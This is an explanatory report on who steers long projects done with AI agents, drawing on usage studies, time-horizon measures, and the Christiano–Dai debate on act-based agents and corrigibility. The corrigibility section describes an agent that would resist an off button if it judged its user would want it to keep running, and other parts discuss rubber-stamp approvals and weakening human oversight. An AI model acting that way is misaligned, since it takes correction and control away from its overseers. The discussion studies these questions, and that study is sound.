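# Who steers long projects done with AI assistants: the evidence from software, research and strategy

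## What counts as human direction, and how it is measured

Language-model assistants are programs that answer requests in ordinary language and help with work such as writing, programming and analysis. An agent is an assistant that takes many actions in a row with tools, such as running commands and editing files, before it reports back. People now use both on projects that last days or months. Somebody has to decide what such a project aims at, which approach it takes and what counts as done. Human direction is a person's actual influence on those decisions.

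The word "actual" matters because how often a person intervenes doesn't show who set the project's course. A person can approve every step of a project whose course came entirely from the agent's proposals, or set the course in one page of instructions and then leave the agent alone for a week. This difference bears on an older question in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. The question is whether an AI that only serves what a person wants next can help that person carry out sophisticated long-term plans. The answer depends partly on how much of the long-term planning people still do.

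### An ordinary project, from the goal to the next session

Suppose the registrar of a small museum wants a coding agent to turn thirty years of spreadsheets into a public online catalogue. She starts by giving the agent this goal. She may also write a file of standing instructions, such as to leave the original spreadsheets alone and never publish a donor's address. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee agents, and one of the developers called such a file "the most important asset".

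The next step is plan approval, in which the person accepts or rejects a plan before the work begins. In the plan mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent reads files and runs exploratory commands but in most set-ups cannot edit the source until the person accepts a written plan. According to Anthropic's documentation, the person can accept the plan and let the agent run, accept it and check each edit, or send it back with changes. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes much the same arrangement in a rival product and advises users to skip it for obvious bug fixes and renames.

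A session is one continuous piece of work between a person and an agent, made up of the person's prompts and the actions the agent takes in response. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of some 400,000 sessions, a typical Claude Code session had about four rounds of prompt and response, and each prompt led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred.

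While working, the agent may stop at a permission prompt to request approval for an action before taking it. For example, it might ask the registrar to approve deleting a folder of duplicate photographs. The number of prompts she sees depends on a setting. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model reviews the actions in her place.

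A person can also intervene unasked, by correcting, redirecting or stopping an agent during a task. A count of these interventions includes far more repairs than changes to the project's requirements. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, people were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Only 5% were changes to the requirements.

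When the agent reports back, the registrar reviews the result. Review, meaning a person's check of finished work, can be thorough or cursory. She might compare fifty catalogue entries with the spreadsheets, or only check that the automatic tests passed. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, and some treated the agreed plan as an accurate record of what the agent did.

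A few days later she opens a new session, and much depends on what carries over from the last one. One developer in the same interviews complained that an agent would make an important technical decision in one part of a project, lose track of it hours later and decide differently elsewhere. Keeping a project consistent across sessions is a large part of directing long work, and someone has to do it, but measurements that treat each session separately leave it out.

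### Two piles of decisions

Anthropic's study of sessions separates planning decisions from execution decisions. Planning decisions are about what to do, which approach to take or what counts as finished. Execution decisions are about how to carry out a plan, such as which file to change or which command to run. A model reads each transcript, lists the meaningful decisions and credits each one to the person or the agent.

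Suppose the registrar and her agent make 60 decisions in the first month. Ten are about planning, such as whether to show objects on loan and how many errors are tolerable at launch. The other 50 are about execution, such as file names and search code. The registrar makes 7 of the planning decisions (70%) and 10 of the execution decisions (20%), close to the averages that Anthropic found in real sessions. Overall, she makes 17 of the 60 decisions, or 28%, which could give the impression that the agent runs the museum's project. Two variations on this example show what is wrong with that figure.

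| | Planning decisions she makes | Execution decisions she makes | Single "share of control" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project as described | 7 of 10 | 10 of 50 | 17 of 60 (28%) |
| The agent works in smaller steps | 7 of 10 | 10 of 150 | 17 of 160 (11%) |
| She leaves the plan to the agent and picks details | 0 of 10 | 17 of 50 | 17 of 60 (28%) |

In the second row, she has the same influence on the catalogue as before, but her share has dropped by more than half because the agent splits its work into smaller pieces. In the third row, her share is unchanged even though she has given up every choice about what the catalogue is for.

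Sorting decisions into separate piles removes that problem but leaves others. A count of seven out of ten gives every decision equal weight, so the agent's three may include the one that matters most. The border between the piles is also debatable. Anthropic files the choice of programming language under execution, which is fair for an afternoon's work, but for a catalogue that must last twenty years, the language determines who will be able to repair it. It also matters who wrote the options. When Claude Code stops of its own accord, the most common reason (35% of stops) is to offer the person a choice between approaches. If the registrar picks the second of three, a count may well credit the decision to her, even though Claude Code chose which options she saw.

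Approvals are harder to interpret because some are rubber stamps, meaning they would have been given even if the proposal were unsound. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one way this happens, in which users who click "approve" again and again stop paying close attention to what they approve. A record of approvals can't show what someone would have done with a bad proposal. A registrar who accepts 200 actions out of 200 may not have read them, or she may have read them all and found nothing wrong. Telling the two apart requires giving her an unsound proposal and seeing whether she approves it.

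### Five kinds of evidence

Most large-scale figures on human direction come from usage logs, the records that a company's servers keep of real sessions. Logs cover many sessions and show what people did, regardless of what they remember or say about it. Their main gap is everything that happens outside the session. If the registrar's director settled the scope of the catalogue over lunch, the logs won't contain that decision. Nor can Anthropic see whether anyone later used the code or threw it away. Its study of decisions also excludes sessions that run without a person present, which it calls a substantial share of activity. The study relies on a model to read the transcripts and classify the decisions. Anthropic checked some of its classifications against automatic records and found that over 90% of sessions labelled as writing or changing code did show code changes. This is a good check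 on what kind of work took place, but it doesn't test the classification of who decided what. Anthropic concedes that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as a standard.

Companies also measure their own staff, which gets closer to long projects because the company knows what the work was for. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session inside Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled. Better agents would produce both changes. Interventions would also fall if people had stopped watching, so the success rate is needed to interpret the drop. Outsiders usually cannot check either figure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then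 redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could speed up other AI developers.

Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, which logs and internal figures cannot do. An experimenter can plant a dangerous command among harmless ones, or give the same task to people with and without an agent. But an experiment that lasts an afternoon has no later sessions or forgotten decisions from last month, and its participants do not have to live with the result. The experimenter also normally sets the goal and the test of success in advance, so several of the most important planning decisions are made before the participant arrives.

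Surveys and interviews can reveal the reasons behind behaviour. Interviews showed that developers spend so much effort on plans because they hope to save themselves review later. But interviews are a poor way to measure how common a behaviour is. Twelve of the 17 developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most of the tasks the developers gave to agents were small. People can also be honestly mistaken about how careful they were. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, and said of the code that he "reviewed every line and they looked legit". He may have read every line, but his report cannot establish whether he could have spotted a bad one.

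Single case studies are the only evidence that regularly covers a whole project from start to finish. They show that something can happen but give little indication of how often, since people seldom write up the projects they abandoned. They also tend to make the agent look more self-directed than it was, because people had already specified much of the work. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, lists showpieces in which agents wrote a web browser and a C compiler and moved a large game to a new platform, work that would take a person weeks or months. She notes that all were very well specified. A C compiler, for example, has to accept a language that other people defined decades ago, so a great deal of human planning went into the project before anyone typed a prompt.

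All five raise a possible conflict of interest. Anthropic sells the agent whose use it measures, and much of the best data on that use is Anthropic's. The company is often frank about the limits of its figures, and nothing suggests that they are false. But it chooses which questions to study with the logs, and nobody else can use them to study different ones.

### Time horizon, and how fast findings go out of date

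Discussions of human direction lean heavily on one measure of what agents can do alone. The time horizon of a model is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks and times them, then runs the model on the same tasks several times each. It fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

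p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t)).

The constants a and b describe the model under test. The horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, so log t = a/b there.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though readers often mistake it for the time an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish much faster than people do. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at nearly five hours. In practice, Anthropic found that the median stretch of work between a prompt and the agent's next stop was about 45 seconds, and only about one in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed on another third, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on each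 two-hour task.

The figures are also rough. METR (2026) stressed in a note on the measure's limits that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and found the jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that varying the treatment of human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

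The content of the tasks matters more than the error bars for the question of who steers. The tasks in the suite behind those figures are self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic test of success. Someone has already chosen the goal and defined "done", so the horizon mostly measures execution, plus any planning within a fixed assignment. In its note, METR adds that the suite had no tasks involving repeated exchanges with a person. It also warns against using the horizon to forecast human effort, because an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each intervention will then take more work. The gap between test and workplace looks wide. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in its internal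 work, at an 80% success rate.

Still, the pace of change limits how long any finding about people and agents stays valid. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached around 12 hours, and Cotra had abandoned her guess as much too low. For METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also changed the measure by adding tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

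A study of how often an agent goes wrong can therefore be out of date once the next model is released. Findings about human attention should last longer because people change more slowly than models, but changes to the products can date these findings too. When Anthropic reported in February 2026 that experienced users let the agent run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the setting. Current versions normally start in auto mode, and users who want to approve each action have to turn that setting on.

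## Three views of where human steering is heading

Each new model can make the last study out of date, so a forecast of who will steer long projects has to rest on reasons why people would keep or lose their influence. Three arguments offer such reasons. The first is that an AI that helps with the next step is enough, and people will keep steering. The second is that people will go on approving things without influencing them, because nobody can attend to everything that needs approval. The third is that human judgement is the weak point, so an AI that defers to it will plan badly.

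The people who made these arguments were mostly writing about future systems far more capable than today's, about algorithms in government offices, or about the whole economy. Few had coding agents in mind, but their reasoning still applies to a project of a few months, such as the museum registrar's online catalogue.

### Help with the next step is enough

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has worked at OpenAI, proposed building "act-based agents", which choose each action according to what their user would want done in the near term and have no long-term goals of their own. The registrar wants her catalogue to outlive her. An act-based agent would work out what she would want done now, such as repairing the broken dates before importing more records, and do that, rather than adopt her goal and pursue it by whatever route looked best. The long-term goal would remain hers and would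 shape the project through a series of short-term wishes.

It matters which of the user's wishes an act-based agent serves. The computer scientist Wei Dai, who has questioned Christiano closely about the idea, traces a change in the term's meaning in *List of resolved confusions about IDA*, his glossary of Christiano's terms. "Act-based" first described an agent that did what the user would do or would approve of. Most people now use it for an agent that serves the user's "short-term preferences-on-reflection", meaning what she would want done next if she had a long time to think about it.

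A commenter on Dai's list illustrated the phrase with AlphaZero, a chess-playing program. AlphaZero's long-term preference is to win the game. Its short-term preference is the move that its neural network proposes at a glance, and its short-term preference-on-reflection is the move it settles on after searching through a great many continuations. If the program reasons well, a reply added, its rating of a move m after enough reflection is simply

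P(win | m),

the true probability of winning after making that move. The preference concerns only the next move, but the rating takes in the rest of the game. Christiano made the same point when someone objected that an AI serving short-term preferences would give people junk food because they like the taste. He answered that his ranking of what happens soon depends on what it leads to later.

In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano argued that an act-based agent, which serves its user's short-term preferences, would keep the user informed and in control without any special mechanism. A "corrigible" AI is one that accepts correction, but Christiano uses the term broadly, to include helping people find mistakes in the AI, avoid unpleasant surprises and stay in control of their resources. People want all of this in the short term, so an act-based agent would provide it. It would turn off when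 someone pressed the off button because the person wanted it to. An agent with a fixed long-term goal would have a reason to resist, since it could not reach the goal once somebody had shut it down or rewritten it.

The argument allows for a good deal of error. An AI needs only a rough model of the registrar to predict that she doesn't want it to lie to her. If it cooperated only because it shared her long-term values, a slight mismatch in those values could make them adversaries. Christiano also expects errors to shrink over time, because an agent that understands her wishes imperfectly can still tell that she wants it to understand them better. He calls this "a broad basin of attraction", meaning that many different starting points lead to the same result. A later essay, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, defends the similar aim of an AI that follows instructions safely.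 According to the essay, such an AI most needs a motive to reject rogue actions, and long-term goals should be left out where possible.

Christiano concedes that act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users, and he thinks this is partly why they are safe. He also thinks it would be fine for a user to take a few days to evaluate a decision that the AI made in seconds. The user could get help from other AI assistants or hand the job to people she trusts. Christiano means the arrangement to last only until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times as capable as it was when he wrote.

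A safe agent could still lose to a rival that plans decades ahead, a problem Christiano (2019) addresses in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with alien goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a strategy that would gain them about as much influence. The name comes from game theory. In some symmetric games an extra move can never hurt, so the second player cannot have a winning strategy. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then follow it, and both players would win, which is impossible. In Christiano's version, "stealing" a strategy means coming up with one that works as well. Nobody copies a rival's plans, as Dai points out in the list.

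Suppose an AI with alien goals controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If each group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, its share stays equal to the AI's, and people keep 99% of the total.

This connects to short-term preferences through flexible influence, meaning money, knowledge and other resources that people can later use however they choose. The registrar can want more options now, and want to stay in charge of them, without knowing what her museum should be in fifty years. An agent serving that wish could plan as far ahead as any rival. Christiano calls this an assumption and was interested in finding ways it could fail.

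Current usage seems to roughly fit this view, at least in software, where Anthropic finds that people mostly decide what to do and agents mostly decide how to do it.

### Approval becomes a formality

Christiano's picture requires someone to judge the agent's proposals. Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, sees promise in the basic idea but explains why a person cannot literally do the judging. One human going about the day considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and supervising a useful amount of AI work would take billions or trillions of evaluations. Many plans would also depend on concepts that no supervisor has. A learned imitation of the supervisor would have to do the judging inside the AI, and Byrnes does not yet have an answer to what happens when the imitation diverges from the real person.

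People oversee algorithms badly even when they have far fewer decisions to judge. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms in government. Some restrict decisions that an algorithm makes alone, some emphasize that officials may overrule it, and others require the human contribution to be meaningful. All of them assume that people can oversee an algorithm effectively, but Green concluded from the research that people mostly can't. They defer to bad recommendations and overrule good ones, and training does not reliably correct either mistake.

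Green also argues that the policies can do harm. An official's signature creates a false sense of security, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm. When the algorithm goes wrong, the official takes the blame despite having had little chance of catching the error, while the agency and the vendor escape it. Green would require agencies to show evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

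Workload is part of the problem. Commenting on Google's Gmail spam protection, Green told the Financial Times that human overseers "have many cases to review" on a tight schedule (*Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, Ford School, 2025). Agents make this worse. Suppose the registrar needs 30 seconds to check one action properly. Claude Code averages about ten actions per prompt, so checking them all would take her five minutes, while the agent typically works for less than one. Claude Code users approve most of the permission prompts they see, though a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that they are approving without checking.

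Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone is careless. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and thought. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so an economy that failed to serve people would soon run short of workers and customers. If AI can do the work, that dependence weakens, and so does deliberate steering, since a strike has little force when the employer can replace the strikers with software.

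In this account, competition drives the process. A company that keeps strict human oversight moves more slowly than one that gives its AI systems real authority, and it may eventually go out of business. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to be "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee" in any case. They also predict that people and firms will stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over. For a long project this may be the most damaging step, because a registrar who never learned how the catalogue's database works can't tell a good proposal about it from a bad one. The loss of influence might be hard to notice, because the economy could grow quickly while people had less and less say in what it produced.

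If this is right, Christiano's agents would not be enough, because each might serve its user faithfully while competition pushed all the users to delegate more than they wanted to. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions won't prevent this.

Neither work settles what will happen to someone running a project with an agent. Green's evidence concerns people who judge recommendations they had no part in framing. The registrar wrote the goal and the standing instructions herself, and she could approve every file edit without checking it while still controlling what the catalogue is for. Showing that her steering has become a formality would require evidence that she fails to pay attention to plans as well as details. *Gradual Disempowerment* forecasts from incentives and includes little measurement of how far the process has gone. *Why do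 we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence.

Christiano's natural answer to the problem of attention is that other AI assistants can do most of the checking. People then have less to read, but they have to decide how far to trust those assistants, and they cannot check that decision by reading everything themselves.

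### Human judgement is the weak part

In the comments on Christiano's strategy-stealing post, Dai objected that Christiano's agents would defer to people too much, even if people paid perfect attention. He wrote that a human user will make all kinds of mistakes in pursuing her own goals, compared with an ideal strategist. An AI that respects those mistakes will do much worse than one that correctly understands her goals and plans for them with superhuman skill, especially if other AI systems are ready to exploit her errors. Dai saw a "fundamental tension" between respecting a person's short-term preferences and succeeding in the long run.

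The objection directly challenges strategy-stealing. Dai noted that one human mistake is failing to understand a complex or subtle strategy, and a person who can't understand a strategy can't adopt it. Elsewhere he added that people may not recognise a valuable resource when they see one. For example, the registrar might tell her agent to discard the old donors' letters to save space, unaware that in ten years they will be the most valued part of the collection.

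Christiano replied that Dai had the wrong kind of preference in mind. By a short-term preference he meant something closer to a request to make money and keep the person in control of the company and its profits than to an instruction such as "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable". An agent serving the broader request is free to ignore the tip about cars.

Dai suspected that Christiano was using the term in two senses. Christiano gave narrow examples of preferences when arguing that his agents were safe, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, but ones as broad as "acquire flexible influence" when arguing that they could compete. Christiano answered that the narrow examples described components used in training. His scheme, iterated distillation and amplification (the IDA of Dai's list), repeatedly trains a new AI on the judgements of a more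 capable system built from earlier AIs. The final AI would therefore know far more about useful resources than any of its users.

He also said that "remaining in control" must be judged on reflection, because in a complicated situation a person can't tell whether she is in control. The registrar may feel in charge of her catalogue because she approves every change, while the agent's choice of software has tied her, without her noticing, to a supplier she cannot leave. If the agent served only her present impression of control, it could leave her in that position, and she would be satisfied. So the agent has to serve her interests in being in control and being well informed as she would understand them after long thought.

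Dai pointed out that this answer can conflict with corrigibility. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had defined a corrigible AI as one that cooperates with "what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", such as pressing an off button. An agent that serves its user's reflective preferences would resist when she pressed the button if it had concluded, rightly or wrongly, that on reflection she would want it to keep running. Christiano accepted that people might want to enforce obedience to correction in all cases, as a safeguard, even where they would not prefer it on reflection. Dai added that the AI would also have to learn the right way to extrapolate a person's views, and to start from the right person. Christiano agreed that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, and said "that seems like the main way that you are going to fail".

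The two men ended the exchange closer than their opening positions suggest. Christiano's agent can compete because it acts on its prediction of what its user would conclude, even when that contradicts what she says today, so the AI already does some of the steering. An agent could instead explain its reasons and let her decide, which works as long as she can follow the explanation. In an interview, Christiano described a harder case, in which an AI proposes a particle accelerator design and supports it with a physics argument that no one can follow. People can approve such proposals and see what happens, or refuse them and permanently give up many of the things the AI could do for them.

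*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports that AI systems whose goals extend at most one time step ahead are often corrigible but perform worse, and that existing techniques recover only part of the lost performance. These goals are much narrower than Christiano's preferences-on-reflection, so the finding is stronger evidence against literal next-step help than against his version.

Dai's argument also has a gap, because it compares the deferential AI with one that correctly understands what the user wants, and nobody knows how to confirm that an AI does. If the agent only partly understands the registrar, her corrections have some value, which depends on how often she is right when they disagree. Suppose she overrules the agent on 20 planning decisions, and in each case one of them is right. If she is right 14 times, she improves 14 decisions and spoils 6. With a better agent she might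 be right only 5 times, and overruling it would then spoil 15 decisions and improve 5. These counts treat every decision as equally important, though, and a single correction that stops the agent from destroying the original records could outweigh all the rest.

It is also hard to tell whether the agent's strategy was better. In the discussion under Byrnes's essay, one commenter wondered whether brilliant people go into mathematics because others can easily verify the results, whereas philosophy and long-term strategy are hard to judge. Another disagreed about strategy, arguing that its goals are either achieved or not. That is true, but the result may arrive years later, and a project usually happens only once, so the registrar can't compare her catalogue with the one she would have had if she had overruled the agent.

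### Where the views part

Part of this disagreement is about things people can observe, such as who makes the planning decisions. As long as people decide what projects are for and when they are finished, approval has become a formality only for the details. If agents take over more of the planning decisions with each new model, that supports Kulveit and colleagues' view. Dai could also explain the shift as people sensibly deferring to better judgement, so it would matter whether the projects turned out better.

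Someone can make all the big decisions and still miss a ruinous mistake in the work, so whether human checks catch errors is a separate question. If people rarely catch errors in agents' work, Green's findings from government offices would extend to agents. This would weaken Christiano's view only if people also failed to catch errors with the help of other AI assistants.

Dai's case for giving agents more say over plans depends on whether their plans improve as the models become more capable. Longer time horizons may not be evidence of this, since they mostly measure execution. If agents get much better at carrying out plans but only slightly better at making them, human steering will remain useful for longer than the time-horizon figures suggest.

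The last point is whether good help at each step adds up to a good result. A person might get good advice on every decision and still finish with a catalogue that nobody uses, because the question of who it was for never came up. Christiano's view requires that good short-term help, repeated and properly reflective, also serves long-term plans. Testing this requires results from the end of a project, such as whether the business made money, not just records of how satisfied people were with each answer.

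## Software projects: who decides what gets built

Software engineers were the first to use agents at scale, and in early 2026 software still accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through Anthropic's public API. If agents are taking over planning decisions from people on long projects, this should show up in software first.

Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, published in June 2026, is the largest attempt to measure who decides what gets built. It covers sessions run by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. More than half of the sessions were for writing, fixing or testing code. The rest were for other tasks, including running software, planning changes, analysing data and writing documents.

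### Planning and execution in the average session

The classifier is a model that reads each session's transcript and attributes the decisions in it. On average, it credits the user with about 70% of a session's planning decisions and about 20% of its execution decisions.

These are averages over sessions, and a long project consists of many sessions. Suppose the museum registrar's catalogue takes ten. In the first, the agent proposes the database, the format of the records and the way search will work, and she makes only 2 of the 10 planning decisions. In each of the other nine she makes 3 of 4, on matters such as the order of the search results. Her average share is

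(20% + 9 × 75%) / 10 = 69.5%,

which is almost exactly Anthropic's figure, although the agent made most of the choices that shaped the catalogue. An average of 70% is equally compatible with a project that she planned herself from the start.

The average covers sessions that people ran very differently. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. So when the agent does most of the planning, it also does more work before the person next has a say.

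### What knowledgeable users add

If it matters a lot how well the user understands the problem, agents aren't supplying all the judgement a project needs. Anthropic had a model rate each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The model based its rating on how precisely people framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more than Claude corrected them. The rating has little to do with job titles. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catches the case the script gets wrong.

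A session counted as a verified success if a model rated the user's goal as achieved and the transcript also contained hard evidence of this, such as passing tests or a saved change to the code. A session "hit trouble" if the transcript contained similar evidence of failure, such as errors or repeated attempts at the same thing. Knowledgeable users did better on every measure.

| | Novices | More expert users |
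|---|---|---|
| Claude's actions per prompt | 5 | 12 (experts) |
| Claude's output per prompt | 600 words | 3,200 words (experts) |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after hitting trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

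Experts might choose easier tasks, so Anthropic compared sessions that involved the same kind of work, at a similar estimated value, in the same month and on the same subject, by people in the same broad occupational group. The gap in success remained. It is harder to correct for the fact that the ratings of the user and the result both come from the same transcript. When an agent misunderstands a good request, the user may spend the session struggling and look like a novice.

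Most of the benefit of expertise comes between novice and intermediate, so a working grasp of the problem is nearly as useful as mastery. Training as a programmer matters less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else 29%. This fits the idea that people contribute knowledge of what the result should be. Anthropic suggests watching the gap between novices and experts, because a narrowing gap may mean models are starting to supply the judgement that users now bring.

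Over the seven months, the share of sessions that people spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent running software rose from 14% to 21%, and the share spent on writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to 20%. The estimated value of the average session, based on what freelancers charge for similar work, rose by 27%. People seem to be spending less time on repairs and more on new work, which would help them direct their projects if it leaves them more time to think about the plan. But many people learn how their program works by debugging it, and a registrar who never has to find out why the search page is broken may be less able to judge the agent's next proposal for it. The figures can't separate these effects, and some of the change may come from new users who brought different work.

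### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's autonomy study, published in February 2026, looked at how people supervise the AI during a session. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full auto-approval, with no permission prompts, in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750. But more experienced users also interrupted more often, on about 9% of turns (the work that follows one prompt), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

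Anthropic thinks people direct their supervision better as they gain experience. A beginner who approves every action in advance has little reason to interrupt the agent, because he can refuse an action before it happens. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something looks wrong. On this view, effective supervision depends on whether people can intervene when they need to, and requiring them to approve every action would slow the work without necessarily making it safer.

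The same numbers could also mean that people supervise less overall, because interruptions per turn are a poor measure if turns get longer. Nobody has published the number of actions per turn by experience with the tool, but the June study's figures for expertise, which is not the same as experience, give a rough idea. If a beginner's turn has 5 actions and he interrupts 5% of turns, he interrupts once per 100 actions. If an experienced user's turn has 12 actions and she interrupts 9% of turns, she interrupts once per 133. She interrupts more often per turn but less often per action, and she has also stopped approving many of the actions beforehand.

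Some of the pattern may not come from learning to supervise. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code's default at the time pushed beginners towards approving each action. The study also compares light users with very heavy ones. Its data on auto-approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start.

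Other companies' agents seem to get less supervision on harder work. Among actions that agents took through Anthropic's public interface, 87% of those on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% of those on highly complex tasks such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because the model used to classify the actions sometimes labelled them as involving a person when none was involved. The drop occurs because approving every step is less practical when there are thousands of them, but reduced supervision can still be harmful.

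The best evidence for better-aimed supervision comes from inside Anthropic, where interventions fell while success on the hardest tasks rose. But the success rate, as judged by Claude, covers only the most difficult of four task categories, while the intervention figure is an average per session. People may have mostly stopped intervening in easy sessions, where they had little to add.

I would take from this that supervision has moved from approving to watching, and that nobody yet knows how well people watch.

 

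Interruptions mostly concern how the agent carries out the work. Few change a project's requirements, so people could interrupt half as often and still decide what the project was for. The agent also has some influence over when people steer. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Answering these questions gives people a say in the project, but only on the matters the agent asks about.

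### Who writes the plan

Watching people work gives a better idea of where a plan came from than reading a log, where someone who only approved the plan can appear to have come up with it. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 developers and surveyed another 99 between August and October 2025, all with at least three years of professional experience. Each of the 13 worked on their own task with an agent for 45 minutes while thinking aloud, then gave a half-hour interview. For the survey, the researchers emailed 4,141 people who had been active on AI-related projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and kept 99 of the 249 responses.

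The "vibe" in the title refers to vibe coding, in which people trust the agent and hardly look at the code. None of the 13 developers worked that way. The 11 whose work wasn't purely debugging all controlled the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it, and two revised a draft by the agent. Two developers had worked with agents to write plans of about 70 steps, but they never let the agent carry out more than six steps at once. The typical developer gave the agent about two steps per prompt.

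This is stronger evidence of human direction than the 70% figure, because most of these people had produced the plan as well as accepted it. People exercised less control when they worked outside their own field. Nine developers doing familiar work reviewed every change the agent made. Three doing unfamiliar work let the agent lead the coding and didn't necessarily read the code, though they watched what the program did and refused some of the software the agent proposed installing. Both of the developers who began from an agent's draft were also outside their usual field. With so few people, this pattern may be chance, but it matches the poor results of novices in Anthropic's sessions.

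In the survey, 28 people said agents were good at following a well-defined plan and 2 said they were bad at it. For high-level planning, such as designing a whole system, 13 thought agents suitable and 23 thought them unsuitable. Twelve said agents couldn't replace human expertise or decisions, and nobody said they could. The respondents were mostly enthusiasts, which makes their doubts about planning more convincing. Many still wanted the agent's help with planning. Eleven found agents suitable for brainstorming and 5 did not, and one of the observed developers told the agent to challenge his proposals.

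Professional developers have an obvious reason to say they are in charge. The observations covered 45 minutes of work, which is too short to see a plan drift over several weeks. The agents also dated from 2025. In their August 2026 revision of the paper, Huang and colleagues accept that better tools may have changed which tasks suit agents and reduced the need to read every line of code, but they expect that agents will still need human supervision.

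### Bun: eleven days and a million lines

Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so caused crashes and memory leaks for users. In May 2026 he used agents to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the project in unusual detail. Sumner also discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, and that he used an Anthropic model that had not yet been released.

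Before choosing Rust, Sumner had considered continuing to fix bugs one at a time, moving to C++, or imposing strict rules on the Zig code, which had been the plan until he tried the rewrite. Once he had chosen Rust, but before the work began, he decided to convert everything at once, because he had learned from an earlier manual port that gradual conversion leaves a lot of temporary code behind. He also decided to keep the same architecture and follow the old code as closely as possible, so that his team could still maintain it.

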